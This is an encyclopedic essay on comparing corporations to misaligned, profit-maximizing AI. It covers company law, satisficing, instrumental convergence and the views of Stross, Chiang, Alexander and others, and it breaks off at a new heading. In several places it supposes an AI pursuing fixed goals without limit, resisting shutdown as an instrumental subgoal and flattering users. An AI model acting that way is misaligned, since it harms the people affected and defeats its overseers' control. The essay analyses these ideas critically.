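# Corporations as profit-maximizing artificial agents in arguments about AI risk

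## What the comparison claims

A corporation is a company that the law treats as a person separate from its owners, managers and workers. Some science-fiction writers, economists, technologists and critics of arguments about AI risk have compared corporations to the dangerous artificial intelligences that AI-safety researchers describe. They say that people made corporations, which now act under their own names and pursue profit even when this hurts people. If that description is right, artificial agents with harmful goals already exist, and people have lived among them for centuries.

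The comparison uses terms from company law, economics and AI safety. Much of the disagreement about it is over what a few of those terms mean.

### The corporation in law

Company law varies from country to country, but its main features recur. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, anyone can create a corporation by filing a certificate with the state. From the date of filing, the corporation is a "body corporate" that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Lawyers call this separate legal personality. When a delivery company buys a van, the van belongs to the company and not to the shareholders, and if the van hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the company. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court called the corporation "an artificial being", a phrase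 that suits the modern comparison with AI.

Marshall also wrote that this artificial being has a kind of immortality. The legal term is perpetual succession, which means a corporation can remain the same corporation as its people change, even after its founder dies or its shareholders sell. A Delaware corporation lasts indefinitely unless its certificate of incorporation sets an end date, though it can still merge, dissolve or go bankrupt.

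Limited liability protects investors. If an investor buys $1,000 of shares and the company collapses owing $10 million, she loses the $1,000, but the creditors ordinarily cannot take her house. Neither limited liability nor perpetual succession is unique to Delaware. The United Nations' *General features of enterprise groups* describes both in general terms and explains that liability is limited because investors would otherwise risk everything they own on every venture they joined.

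None of these features makes profit the goal. Delaware allows a corporation to form for any lawful purpose, and every Delaware corporation has the power to give money to charity. Whatever drives corporations towards profit has to come from somewhere else, such as their owners, their markets or the courts. (The word "firm" is broader than "corporation". It covers any business, including a plumber working alone who has never filed a certificate.)

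### Profit, maximizers and satisficers

Profit is a firm's revenue minus its costs, and economists count more costs than accountants do. OpenStax's *Key Terms*, a textbook glossary, defines accounting profit as revenue minus explicit costs, and economic profit as what is left after also subtracting implicit costs, the value of whatever the owner gave up. A baker who takes in $200,000 and pays out $150,000 has an accounting profit of $50,000. If she could have earned $60,000 working for someone else, her economic profit is minus $10,000.

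Profit maximization means choosing, among all available actions, the one that yields the most profit. Suppose a workshop can sell q chairs a week at a price of 100 − q dollars each, so that it must cut the price to sell more, and suppose each chair costs $20 to make. Its weekly profit is then

(100 − q) × q − 20q = 80q − q².

Profit is highest at 40 chairs, which sell for $60 each, and comes to $1,600. At 39 or 41 chairs it is $1,599. Economists' general rule is that a firm maximizes profit by expanding output until one more unit would add as much to cost as to revenue.

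A maximizer is an agent that always takes the option it ranks highest. The workshop is a maximizer if it makes exactly 40 chairs. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard theory says that a maximizer multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. In money, that bet is worth €5 on average. With a two-thirds chance of losing, it would be worth nothing, so the maximizer prefers the even chance.

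Maximizing profit is demanding. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Herbert Simon (1978) said that the chooser must know every alternative, know or be able to compute the consequences of each, be certain how much those consequences matter now and later, and have a single scale on which to compare them. The workshop owner would need to know how many chairs she could sell at every price, and whether she should be making tables instead.

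Simon's alternative was the satisficer, an agent that takes the first option it finds that is good enough. A driver who pulls into the first free space within five minutes' walk of the office is satisficing. The threshold for "good enough", called the aspiration level, changes with experience, rising when good options are plentiful and falling when they are scarce. If the owner of the workshop would be content with $1,500 a week and happens to try 30 chairs first, she earns exactly $1,500 and stops looking, so she may never find out that she could have earned another $100.

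The line between satisficing and maximizing is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Simon allowed that in the long run a satisficer whose aspiration level keeps adapting might choose as well as a maximizer, once the effort of searching is counted. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay on the weak points of the argument that AI threatens human survival, says that exact maximization takes more computation than any physical system can do, so real systems can only approximate it and lie somewhere along a spectrum. A thermostat is near one end, and a system that would rebuild the house, pay for research and found a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees is much further along. Whether a corporation is a maximizer is therefore a matter of how hard it looks for something better than what it already has.

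### Terms from the study of AI

"Agent" has a looser meaning in AI than in ordinary speech. Benjamin Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, applies the definition from a leading AI textbook, on which an agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment and acting on it. A robot with a camera and wheels counts, and so does a person. (In economics the word often means somebody who acts on another's behalf, as a manager does for shareholders.)

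An agent is misaligned if it pursues goals that conflict with the interests of the people it affects. A program that ranks videos to increase viewing time, and so keeps children awake until three in the morning, is misaligned with the children and their parents, even if nobody intended the harm. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes a common way this happens, in which designers give a system a measurable but incomplete goal and the system gets better at reaching it, sometimes in situations the designers never considered.

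A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A program that beats everyone at chess would not qualify unless it also outdid the best chemists, lawyers and generals at their own work.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have the same subgoals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. A program set to prove theorems and a program set to breed better wheat would both make more progress with more computers, and neither would reach its goal if somebody switched it off.

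The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to turn everything it can reach into paperclips. It would take the steel from hospital beds without bearing the patients any ill will. The goal sounds harmless, but it becomes dangerous when an AI with enormous ability pursues it without limit. People who compare corporations with AI often replace paperclips with profit.

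### The argument in six steps

Writers rarely set the comparison out in full. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. A corporation is an agent.
2. Its goal is profit.
3. It pursues that goal as a maximizer.
4. The goal conflicts with human interests.
5. A corporation is more capable than any person.
6. So misaligned superhuman agents already exist.

In the conclusion, "agents" comes from step 1, "misaligned" from step 4 and "superhuman" from step 5. Steps 2 and 3 are the reason to expect a conflict, since an agent that cares only about profit and always takes the most profitable option will sacrifice anything else that stands in the way. Any of the five premises can be false while the other four are true.

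Step 1 is easy to grant on the textbook definition, which is broad enough to include a thermostat. But the comparison also requires a corporation to act as a unit, and the people in a corporation may have conflicting aims. Even a corporation that acts as a unit might pursue something other than profit, such as size or an easy life for its managers, in which case step 2 fails. Some versions of the argument name a slightly different goal. Kuipers says that a for-profit corporation's goal is typically to increase shareholder value, which depends on what investors expect the company to earn in future as well as on this year's profit.

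A corporation might seek profit without maximizing it. Simon noted that a firm can survive on positive profits and does not need the highest ones possible. The workshop example shows how much this matters for step 4. Suppose the workshop could save $50 a week by tipping its waste varnish into the river, and no law or customer would ever make it pay. A profit maximizer would tip the varnish. An owner who already earns the $1,500 she aims for has no reason to look for the saving and may never think of it. But a satisficing owner can still pollute. If tipping had been the first method she tried and it had brought in $1,500, she would have carried on with it.

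Step 4 can fail even for a perfect maximizer, because the most profitable action is often to sell people something they want at a price they are glad to pay. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, an essay that makes the comparison, says that firms devoted to maximizing profit have added a lot of value to the world but also do harm in many important cases. So the step is true of only some corporate conduct. It also doesn't specify whose interests count. A corporation that serves its shareholders faithfully while poisoning its neighbours would be aligned with the shareholders but not with the neighbours.

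Step 5 conflates being better than any person at a particular task with being a superintelligence, which would have to excel at nearly everything. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of Boeing, which can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. That ability does not make Boeing a superintelligence, and AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense. "Superhuman" in step 6 is true in the weaker sense but doubtful in the stronger one.

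### Four uses of the conclusion

People who accept step 6, or something close to it, have used it for opposite ends:

- to condemn corporations;
- to dismiss fear of AI;
- to support fear of AI;
- to borrow methods of control, from corporations to AI or the other way round.

These uses lean on different steps, so an objection that is fatal to one may leave another untouched.

The case against corporations rests mostly on step 4. O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* makes this case by describing corporations as machines with a master objective, but the complaint would stand even if corporations were not very intelligent and settled for adequate profits. Pollution in a river does the same harm whether or not the firm upstream was maximizing profit, and a firm does not have to be smarter than a person to pollute.

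Using the comparison to dismiss fear of AI requires assuming much more. The argument is that people have long lived with misaligned superhuman agents and come through it well enough, so they should not fear another kind. This is reassuring only if corporations resemble the feared AI in the respects that make it frightening, so step 3 and the strong reading of step 5 must both hold. If corporations pursue profit only half-heartedly, or are no better at strategy than a clever person, then surviving them is little evidence that people would survive a superintelligence. A related argument is that corporations are the real danger and AI is a distraction. Arbital objects that this needs a separate argument that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely, since two things can be dangerous at once.

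Those who use the comparison to support fear of AI need only the weak reading of step 5. *Companies as proto ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) treats every large company as proof that a system made up entirely of humans can be smarter than any individual and still not aim at human well-being. If step 3 failed, this argument would not be much weaker and might be stronger, because if a loose pursuit of profit already does damage, a relentless pursuit of some other goal could do more. The argument does need step 4 and some reason to think that an AI's goals would go wrong as a company's do.

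Using the comparison to borrow methods of control requires the least agreement about what corporations are. *Corporations as paperclip profit maximizers* expressly declines to argue that corporations and misaligned AI are equivalent, and looks for lessons that regulators and AI-safety researchers could both use. For this purpose, each need only be an agent whose goals can drift away from those of the people in charge of it. A large gap in ability between corporations and AI weakens this use of the comparison. Corporations are restrained partly because their directors are people who can go to prison and who think no faster than the officials watching them. A method that works for those reasons may not carry over to an AI.

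## Who makes the comparison and what they conclude

The comparison is older than the present worry about AI. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), warned in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that people could hand their decisions to machines of metal or to "machines of flesh and blood". He counted bureaus, armies and corporations among the latter. He thought that machines of either sort would fail people who asked them the wrong questions, and he recalled the fairy tales in which somebody gets exactly what he wished for and regrets it. Corporations are only one of Wiener's examples, and his comparison does not involve profit.

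### From aliens to AI

Charles Stross, a British science-fiction writer, first described corporations as aliens. In *Invaders from Mars* (2010), he asked why voters feel so powerless and offered the "admittedly whimsical" hypothesis that the trouble began in the nineteenth century, when American courts started treating corporations as people. According to Frase's summary in *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation* (2010), Stross argued that corporations, after gaining legal personhood, captured democratic politics through corruption and bribery, and that they act as hive organisms whose priorities are not human ones.

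The economist Paul Krugman, quoted in Futurismic's *Aliens among us* (2010), took a different view. He saw "kleptocrats run wild" rather than immortal hive minds at Lehman, AIG and Anglo-Irish, three firms that failed or needed rescue in the financial crisis. These individuals used the corporate form to enrich themselves and often wrecked the corporation in the process. He was objecting to the argument's first step, that a corporation is an agent, since a corporation with its own goals would be unlikely to let its managers ruin it. A Futurismic reader instead compared the corporation to a car, because a drunk driver who crashes a car is the one who goes to prison.

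On LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, *The UFAI among us* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") treated the corporation as an AI made up of people. In the post's example, Joe works for Apple and wants more money for himself. If employees simply passed their values on to the company, Apple would try to enrich Joe. It tries to enrich itself instead, which suggests that the company has a goal of its own. One commenter replied that making money for Apple ultimately makes money for its shareholders, who are people too. Another mentioned executive pay, which suggests that a few well-placed employees do get the company to serve their interests.

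Someone else in the thread asked whether governments and some religions should also count as unfriendly AIs. A participant whom another calls "Eliezer" (presumably Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk) replied that people with certain political leanings call corporations superintelligences but forget to say the same of organizations they are less keen to condemn. His complaint about selective use is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the description fits corporations.

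Cory Doctorow, another science-fiction writer, argued in *Skynet Ascendant* (2015) that corporations lie behind the current dread of AIs like Skynet, which tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. He started from the idea that popular science fiction reveals its readers' hopes and fears, citing the enormous public works in space in stories after the Second World War and the corporate dystopias of the 1980s. He described a corporation as running on a code of accounting rules and financial regulation, with people as its gut bacteria. It depends on them, but it can replace any one of them and attacks the troublesome ones without hostility.

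Doctorow said that this code literally forbids corporations to treat people with empathy, because managers owe a duty to investors and must side with them whenever a worker's or customer's misery would be profitable. This is too strong, at least as a statement of the law, since Delaware allows every corporation to donate to charity. He also argued that AI performed too badly to explain the fear. In 2015 he could point to self-driving cars that worked only on roads that humans had mapped by hand, but this argument no longer holds.

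### Stross's slow AIs

In a December 2017 talk to the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig, Stross compared corporations to AI instead of aliens. He published the text as *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018). He saw little sign that machines with human-like minds were coming soon, and he thought that belief in a technological singularity was religion in disguise. He called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and thought their history might help people learn how the new software would behave.

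Stross dated the invention of AI to some time between 1553 and 1844. The later date is the year of the British Joint Stock Companies Act, which let anyone register a company for a fee. Before then, Stross said, it took a royal charter or an act of Parliament. He took his definition of a corporation from Stewart Kyd, who wrote the first English treatise on corporate law in the 1790s. Kyd called it "a collection of many individuals united into one body", with the capacity to act in several respects as an individual. Stross asked the audience whether this sounded like a piece of software. Kyd's definition does sound like an artificial person, but it doesn't include a goal.

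Elon Musk was publicly afraid of the paperclip maximizer, and Stross replied that three of Musk's own companies were already maximizers. In Stross's description, Tesla maximized batteries, SpaceX maximized payload in orbit and SolarCity maximized solar panels. He said all three had an underlying architecture designed to maximize the return on shareholders' investment, even if they cooked the planet the shareholders live on.

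A few sentences later, Stross gave the goal as revenue. He argued that whatever a company makes, it needs money as mammals need to breathe, because otherwise it goes bust or a bigger company takes it over. He took this as a case of instrumental convergence. But revenue and return to shareholders are different goals. The chair workshop makes the most profit at 40 chairs a week but takes in the most revenue at 50, where sales are $100 higher and profit is $100 lower. Some economists think managers of large companies give up profit for revenue in this way.

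The comparison with breathing also doesn't support the idea of a maximizer, because mammals need to breathe but don't breathe as much as they can. *Corporations as paperclip profit maximizers* similarly compares a business's revenue to an animal's food or an AI's electricity, and there the business only needs to bring in enough to cover its bills. A company with that requirement could be a satisficer. Stross's published text calls making money an instrumental goal, a means to whatever the company is ultimately for. He ended by granting that corporations, unlike the imagined paperclip maximizer, have "multiple agendas", which include their official purpose, profit, expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge. This account is more believable than the slogan, but the company it describes is not a maximizer.

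He was more persuasive about what corporations do to their surroundings. A company can make money by selling something people want, or by influencing the rules so that it profits regardless. Cars need filling stations, pipelines and access to oil. They sell better where towns are spread out, where the law keeps pedestrians off the road and where buses and trams are poor. So the industry hires lobbyists and, when it can get away with it, pays bribes. Stross's British example was Ernest Marples, who as transport minister oversaw the closure of many railway branch lines in the 1960s, during a surge in road building. Marples also made a good deal of money from shares in a motorway construction company.

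Stross conceded that the car industry alone isn't a pure paperclip maximizer. Together with oil, road building and accident insurance, he said, it begins to look like a "paperclip maximizing ecosystem", in which road accidents kill about one and a quarter million people a year as a side effect of selling cars. But an ecosystem is not an agent, since nobody sets a joint goal for carmakers, oil companies and insurers. Their interests can also conflict, because an insurer with fixed premiums saves money when there are fewer crashes. Firms pursuing their own sales without a common plan could cause the same deaths. Cars have also become much safer, which Stross credited to regulation.

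Stross based his conclusion about AI on cases where regulation fails. Industries capture their regulators, because the people who understand a complicated technology mostly come from the companies that sell it. Regulators also act late. The European rule on cookie notices arrived in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track visitors, and Uber had operated for eight years before the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service. Stross expected new kinds of AI to make both problems worse, and he said he had no solution. This part of his argument requires only that corporations have sometimes captured or outpaced their regulators, not that they are maximizers.

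He also blamed the decision in the mid-1990s to pay for the web with advertising, which gave companies a reason to seize as much human attention as they could. Doctorow liked the talk but thought this explanation confused cause and effect. In a post for Boing Boing (2017), he traced the damage to financial deregulation, which had made growth the highest corporate virtue. If readers had paid a tiny sum for each page, he argued, the same companies would have optimized for those payments and spoiled the web anyway. His account implies that reformers could not have prevented the damage by changing the business model alone, though Stross's suggests they might have.

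### Chiang, Alexander and the charge of projection

The American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang published his version, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017), in the same month. He took up Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilization to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that people in technology found this believable because they already knew organizations that behaved this way. In his account, every start-up would like to grow exponentially and crush its competitors until it has a monopoly. He wrote that superintelligence is such a vague idea that one could as easily imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician who proves theorems too abstract for humans, but Silicon Valley imagined "no-holds-barred capitalism".

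The essay's central point is about insight, the ability to notice patterns in one's own behaviour. Chiang used to find it odd that the AI in these stories could outwit humanity but couldn't step back and consider whether its plan was a good idea, as most adults have done at some time. Then he realized that corporations don't do this either. The people who run them presumably can, but the market doesn't reward them for it and leads them to replace their own idea of the good with whatever sells.

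Chiang thought that the doomsayers were sincere and that their fear reflected an inability to think of moderation as a virtue. He rejected the suspicion that technology companies stir up fear of AI to distract people from their own conduct, because Mark Zuckerberg would have had every reason to do so and was rather relaxed about AI. He ended by asking companies to wake up to the consequences of their own conduct.

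Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, replied in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Alexander, 2018). He accepted the resemblance and was willing to extend it. Evolution optimizes for reproduction, politics for getting elected and capitalism for money, so he expected a future AI and a modern corporation to have something in common. But he objected to using the resemblance as evidence that the AI is imaginary. Fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, yet nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one.

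Alexander also objected to explaining a belief by projection, the unconscious habit of attributing one's own faults to others, because the method can be applied to anything. As an illustration, he suggested that physicists imagine giant stars that suck up everything around them because Einstein's fame helps physics departments suck up money that should go to the humanities. He added that Chiang had blamed the wrong people. The theory came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and from Yudkowsky, who Alexander thought was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the Silicon Valley billionaires did.

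Several of Alexander's readers replied that he had mistaken the essay's subject. They said Chiang was writing about capitalism and claiming that it is dangerous for the same sort of reasons that billionaires give for fearing AI. That claim doesn't imply that AI is safe. The essay's closing appeal to companies supports this reading. But Chiang also wrote that sincere fears need not "reflect a real threat", and that people have no need to worry about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. These are claims about AI, so Alexander was entitled to answer them.

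Alexander has the better argument on those claims. A resemblance between corporations and the feared AI can't be a reason to dismiss the fear, and Chiang's remarks about insight make the fear more plausible. In Chiang's account, a company full of people capable of second thoughts carries on because nothing rewards it for stopping, so it would not be odd if a very clever AI did the same. Alexander's example was Facebook, whose staff all know that people value offline friendships, though the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

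The idea's history is less damaging to Chiang than Alexander supposed, since it could have started with a philosopher in Oxford and still caught on among executives because it reminded them of their own business. That resemblance might explain why they believe it, but it wouldn't show that they are wrong. Chiang's one direct argument about AI was that a superintelligence could take almost any form. A commenter on Alexander's post used this against Chiang, arguing that if so many forms are possible, it takes a lack of imagination to suppose that most would be safe to live with. Chiang's complaint about companies still stands because it never depended on a view about AI.

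### AI in corporate hands

The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, who borrowed the phrase "slow AIs" from Stross, saw AI and corporate misconduct as parts of one problem, because companies build and own AI systems and the systems will inherit the companies' objectives. He argued that executives and board members don't prevent the harm because companies pay them partly in stock options, which gives them the same reward function as the company they are meant to govern. A director would lose money, for example, by voting to warn doctors that the company's drug is addictive.

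O'Reilly wanted governments to register powerful AI models much as they register companies, and to require regular audits. He also wanted researchers to train models to balance several goals, and quoted Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who had told him that humans don't optimize but satisfice, meaning they settle for good enough. The remark is in tension with the claim that corporations have one overriding command, because if Nadella satisfices, Microsoft can be a maximizer only if something in the company or its markets overrides his choices.

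In *Maximizing paper clips*, O'Reilly's colleague Loukides (2019) concluded that people should deal first with the maximizers they already have. He found talk of future AI frustrating because it drew attention away from a warming planet and from businesses that raise their share price however much it harms people. He thought that getting these under control would give people the tools to control later maximizers. He may be right about the tools, but the plan works only if people develop them before powerful AI arrives. Loukides thought it might never arrive, which was easier to believe in 2019 than it is now, and he compared the worry, as others had, to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

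Romain Brette, a computational neuroscientist, called large corporations "profit robots" and argued in *On the existential risks of artificial intelligence* that they are largely independent of human beings. Other organizations own most of their shares, and individual people directly hold only 6% of Shell. Corporations spend heavily on advertising, which he regarded as manipulation, and treat the law as a cost, since a company can't go to prison. Volkswagen programmed its cars to hide their emissions during pollution tests, which Brette saw as a company deciding on its own to break the law for profit, without telling shareholders or customers.

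Corporations are less independent of people than Brette made them sound. Mutual funds hold shares on behalf of savers, so people indirectly own much of Shell. Volkswagen could not go to prison, but American courts sent two of its employees there, and Arbital points out that fear of personal liability can stop an executive from maximizing the company's gains. Brette concluded that stories about evil AI are an "anthropomorphic distraction" and that the reasonable worry is that AI will give the profit robots more powerful means. The second claim is plausible, but the first doesn't follow from his argument. He had just explained that a thing without intentions can do great harm by pursuing a fixed criterion, which would be as true of a computer as of a company.

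In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, published in August 2026, Schneier and Sanders start from Chiang's 2021 remark that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism". They agree that people easily confuse the two but want to keep them separate. If a medical practice acquires an AI assistant, each doctor could spend more time with her patients, or the managers could give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. The outcome depends on market incentives, not the software.

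Technological problems are harder to separate from incentives in some of their other cases. They list flattery, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, as a technological problem, but they explain it by the developers' choice to train models that please users, which sounds like an incentive. The distinction also helps little with abilities that are dangerous no matter who has them. One reader replied that nobody should want cheap tools for hacking or making biological weapons to exist, whoever owns them and whatever the economic system.

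### Markets, bureaucracies and states

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, broadened the comparison from corporations to other institutions. They started from a joke among people who work on AI, a drawing of a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) as a shoggoth. In H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, shoggoths are artificial servants that rebelled against their creators. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, describes the one in the drawing as a heaving mass of tentacles and eyestalks behind a human mask. Farrell and Shalizi (2023), in *Behold the AI Shoggoth*, argued that markets and bureaucracies are shoggoths too, and that people have lived among them since the industrial revolution.

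These systems simplify information, as a language model does. When frost kills coffee plants in Brazil, the price of coffee rises, and a café owner in Oslo buys less of it without having heard of the frost. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* credits this view of prices as summaries to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Similarly, a government form reduces a family's circumstances to a few boxes, and a language model reduces a vast quantity of writing to something a person can query. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi compares the models to library catalogues rather than to minds, and admits that the larger idea is a long-standing "semi-crank notion".

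Prices can be misleading and forms can be cruel without having goals, so the comparison to shoggoths doesn't support the claim that artificial agents with harmful aims already exist. It does suggest that people can come to depend on a system that nobody fully understands. The economist Brad DeLong takes up the idea in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025), using Stross's term "slow-AI" for markets, bureaucracies and democracies, all of which process information and coordinate the actions of millions of people. But a market has no directors or legal personality, so DeLong's slow AIs differ in kind from Stross's.

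The political theorist David Runciman keeps the idea of corporations as agents and extends it to states. His book *The Handover* (2023) describes both as artificial persons that people built out of human beings and gave great power long before they built thinking machines. Including states answers the complaint in the LessWrong thread that the comparison spares governments. It also makes profit less central, because states don't pursue it and have done at least as much damage as companies.

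### Companies as a warning about AI

Writers on AI safety forums also use the comparison to answer people who expect a superintelligence to be harmless unless somebody makes it hostile. *Companies as proto ASI* and *Multinational corporations as optimizers* both do this, and the second appeals to readers who already distrust big business. These readers have seen companies pollute and warm the climate while increasing shareholder value, so they are familiar with something powerful pursuing a goal that leaves people out.

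A commenter called this a naive left-wing view and said that China under Mao had polluted more than the West. That is a good objection to blaming profit, but it gives little reason to expect that AI will be safe by default. The same commenter added that neither corporations nor government bureaucracies are aligned by default. If states without shareholders also go wrong, the profit motive is not the only cause, and an AI with a quite different goal might go wrong too.

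Another possible reply is that corporations are aligned with their boards and shareholders, though an AI that faithfully served a dozen people would do little to reassure everyone else. Whether companies are a good guide to AI is a harder question. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* uses them as a reason to worry less about AI.

The table gives the goal that each author attributes to corporations and the conclusion each draws about AI.

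| Author | Goal of the corporation | Conclusion about AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctorow | Returns to investors | Fear of AI is really fear of corporations |
| Stross | Revenue; elsewhere, return to shareholders | Laws that failed to control slow AIs will do worse with fast ones |
| Chiang | Growth and market share | The feared AI is Silicon Valley's picture of itself |
| Alexander | Money | The resemblance is no reason to dismiss the risk |
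| O'Reilly | Profit and shareholder value | AI will inherit the goals of the companies that build it |
| Brette | Profit | AI will make misaligned companies more powerful |
| Farrell and Shalizi | None; they describe markets and bureaucracies | Language models are the latest of many inhuman systems |
| *Multinational corporations as optimizers* | Shareholder value | Corporate harm helps to explain the danger from AI |

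## Whether a corporation is one agent with one goal

The first two steps of the argument are that a corporation is an agent and that its goal is profit. The economists Jensen and Meckling (1976) rejected both. In *Theory of the Firm*, they called the corporation a legal fiction, an artificial construct that allows the law to treat an organization as an individual. They thought it consisted only of people and the contracts among them. A worker sells the company her time, a bank lends it money, and the shareholders buy a claim on whatever is left after it has paid everyone else. Customers have contracts with it too, since they can often demand a refund if a new kettle breaks. Jensen and Meckling therefore thought it made little sense to ask who is inside the firm and who is outside.

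The people involved in a company want different things, and what the company does depends on how their conflicting aims balance out. Jensen and Meckling compared this to a market. The price of wheat results from the dealings of farmers, millers and speculators, and people rarely ask what the wheat market is trying to achieve. Jensen and Meckling thought that asking what a firm's objective should be, or whether it has social responsibilities, mistakenly treats the firm as a person with aims of its own. They did assume that individuals maximize, but they complained that economists had no theory of how individuals' conflicting aims could lead a firm to maximize profit.

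The comparison with a market leaves out the fact that a firm has people who can give orders, while nobody can direct the wheat market. Jensen and Meckling themselves cite Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that a firm begins where authority replaces prices. If a company's board votes to close a factory, the factory closes, and the directors who argued against it have to go along.

Step 2 can also hold in a different form. Even if a legal fiction can't have a goal, its shareholders can, and managers acting for them might adopt it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Against Corporate Contractualism* traces shareholder primacy, the view that directors should put shareholders' returns first, partly to the same 1976 paper. Someone can also reject the idea that companies are people and still think they maximize. In *Corporations seem evil because we anthropomorphize them*, the blogger nablatheta argues that people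 should stop judging companies as they judge a neighbour and treat them as optimizers, which respond to incentives and not to appeals to conscience.

### What makes a group an agent

The philosopher Christian List disagrees with Jensen and Meckling about step 1. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, he says that an agent must represent how things are, have a goal for how they should be, and be able to act on the two together. A company could meet these conditions with its sales forecasts, its targets and a staff that carries out its plans. The pedestrians on a street don't meet them. Striking workers aren't a single agent either, in List's view, because each is still acting for himself, even though they act together.

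List mainly argues by comparison with physics. Physicists believe in gravity because they can't explain certain things without it. List thinks that if social scientists likewise can't explain an organization's behavior without attributing aims to it, they have a provisional reason to believe it really has them. This holds even if its members disagree bitterly about those aims, as long as explaining its behavior still requires attributing them to it.

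List adds that a profit-maximizing firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested, rational agent better than any human does. This is weaker evidence that a firm is an agent than it seems, because the standard theory of the firm, as Jensen and Meckling complained, is really a theory of markets that treats the firm as a "black box". An economist can use the theory to predict how bakeries will respond to a flour tax without showing that a bakery believes or wants anything. List's conditions are a better test because one can check them by looking inside a particular company.

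He then describes group agents as a special case of AI that runs on social instead of electronic hardware. He adds that an AI, though designed by people, may need little from them once it is running, while a company can act only through its members.

### Three directors and a factory

An agent's views also have to be consistent, and voting doesn't guarantee that. Suppose three directors agree that their company should build a factory if and only if demand is going to grow and the builders can keep to the budget. Ana believes both things, so she votes to build. Ben expects demand to grow but doesn't trust the budget, and Carla trusts the budget but expects demand to stall, so they both vote against. A majority then believes that each condition is met, yet a majority votes against the factory.

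| | Will demand grow? | Will the budget hold? | Build the factory? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's positions are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. The board votes two to one that demand will grow, two to one that the budget will hold, and two to one against building, although everyone agreed that the first two would be reason enough to build. This can happen even if all the directors want the company to make as much money as possible, because they disagree only about the facts.

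Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2001) proved that a better way of counting votes can't remove it in general. Suppose a procedure accepts any consistent set of views from each director, gives every director equal weight, and settles each question by applying the same rule to the votes on that question alone. When the questions are linked as these are, no such procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

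A board that wants to be consistent has to give something up. It could vote only on demand and the budget and base its decision about the factory on those votes, but then it would build a factory that two of its three directors oppose. It could vote only on the factory and reject it without an agreed reason, but that would be awkward if the next decision, perhaps about hiring, depended on whether demand will grow. Everyone could also defer to Ana.

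Suppose the factory also needs a permit, and each director doubts a different one of the three requirements. If the board votes only on the requirements, each one passes two to one, and the board builds a factory that all three directors think is a mistake. List cites results of this kind to show that a group's attitudes may belong to none of its members. They also show how a company could do something that nobody in it wants without having a mysterious will of its own.

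A group's preferences can be inconsistent in a similar way. This matters for the word "maximizer" because an agent can't choose its highest-ranked option if it doesn't have one. Suppose the three directors have $10 million to spend.

- Ana would most like to build the factory, then pay a dividend, then repay debt.
- Ben's order is dividend, debt, factory.
- Carla's order is debt, factory, dividend.

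Two of the three directors prefer the factory to the dividend, two prefer the dividend to repaying debt, and two prefer repaying debt to the factory. Whatever the board chooses, a majority would prefer another option. If the chair first calls a vote between the factory and the dividend, and then one between the winner and debt repayment, the company repays its debt. If she starts with the dividend and debt repayment, it builds the factory.

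Economists have long known about such cycles, and List and Pettit (2004), in a second paper titled *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, compared their own theorem with the older results on preferences. A board caught in a cycle isn't a poor maximizer of profit, since it has no highest-ranked option to take. (Yudkowsky has likewise remarked that the theorems connecting coherent choices with maximizing do not fit corporations.)

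A corporation's preferences can be as consistent as one person's if that person makes its decisions. Henry Ford had this kind of control over the Ford Motor Company in 1916. The Michigan Supreme Court later found that no plan could go ahead without his consent and that nobody could join the board without his favour. But Ford wanted other things besides profit, and two of his shareholders sued him.

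### Whether the law requires profit

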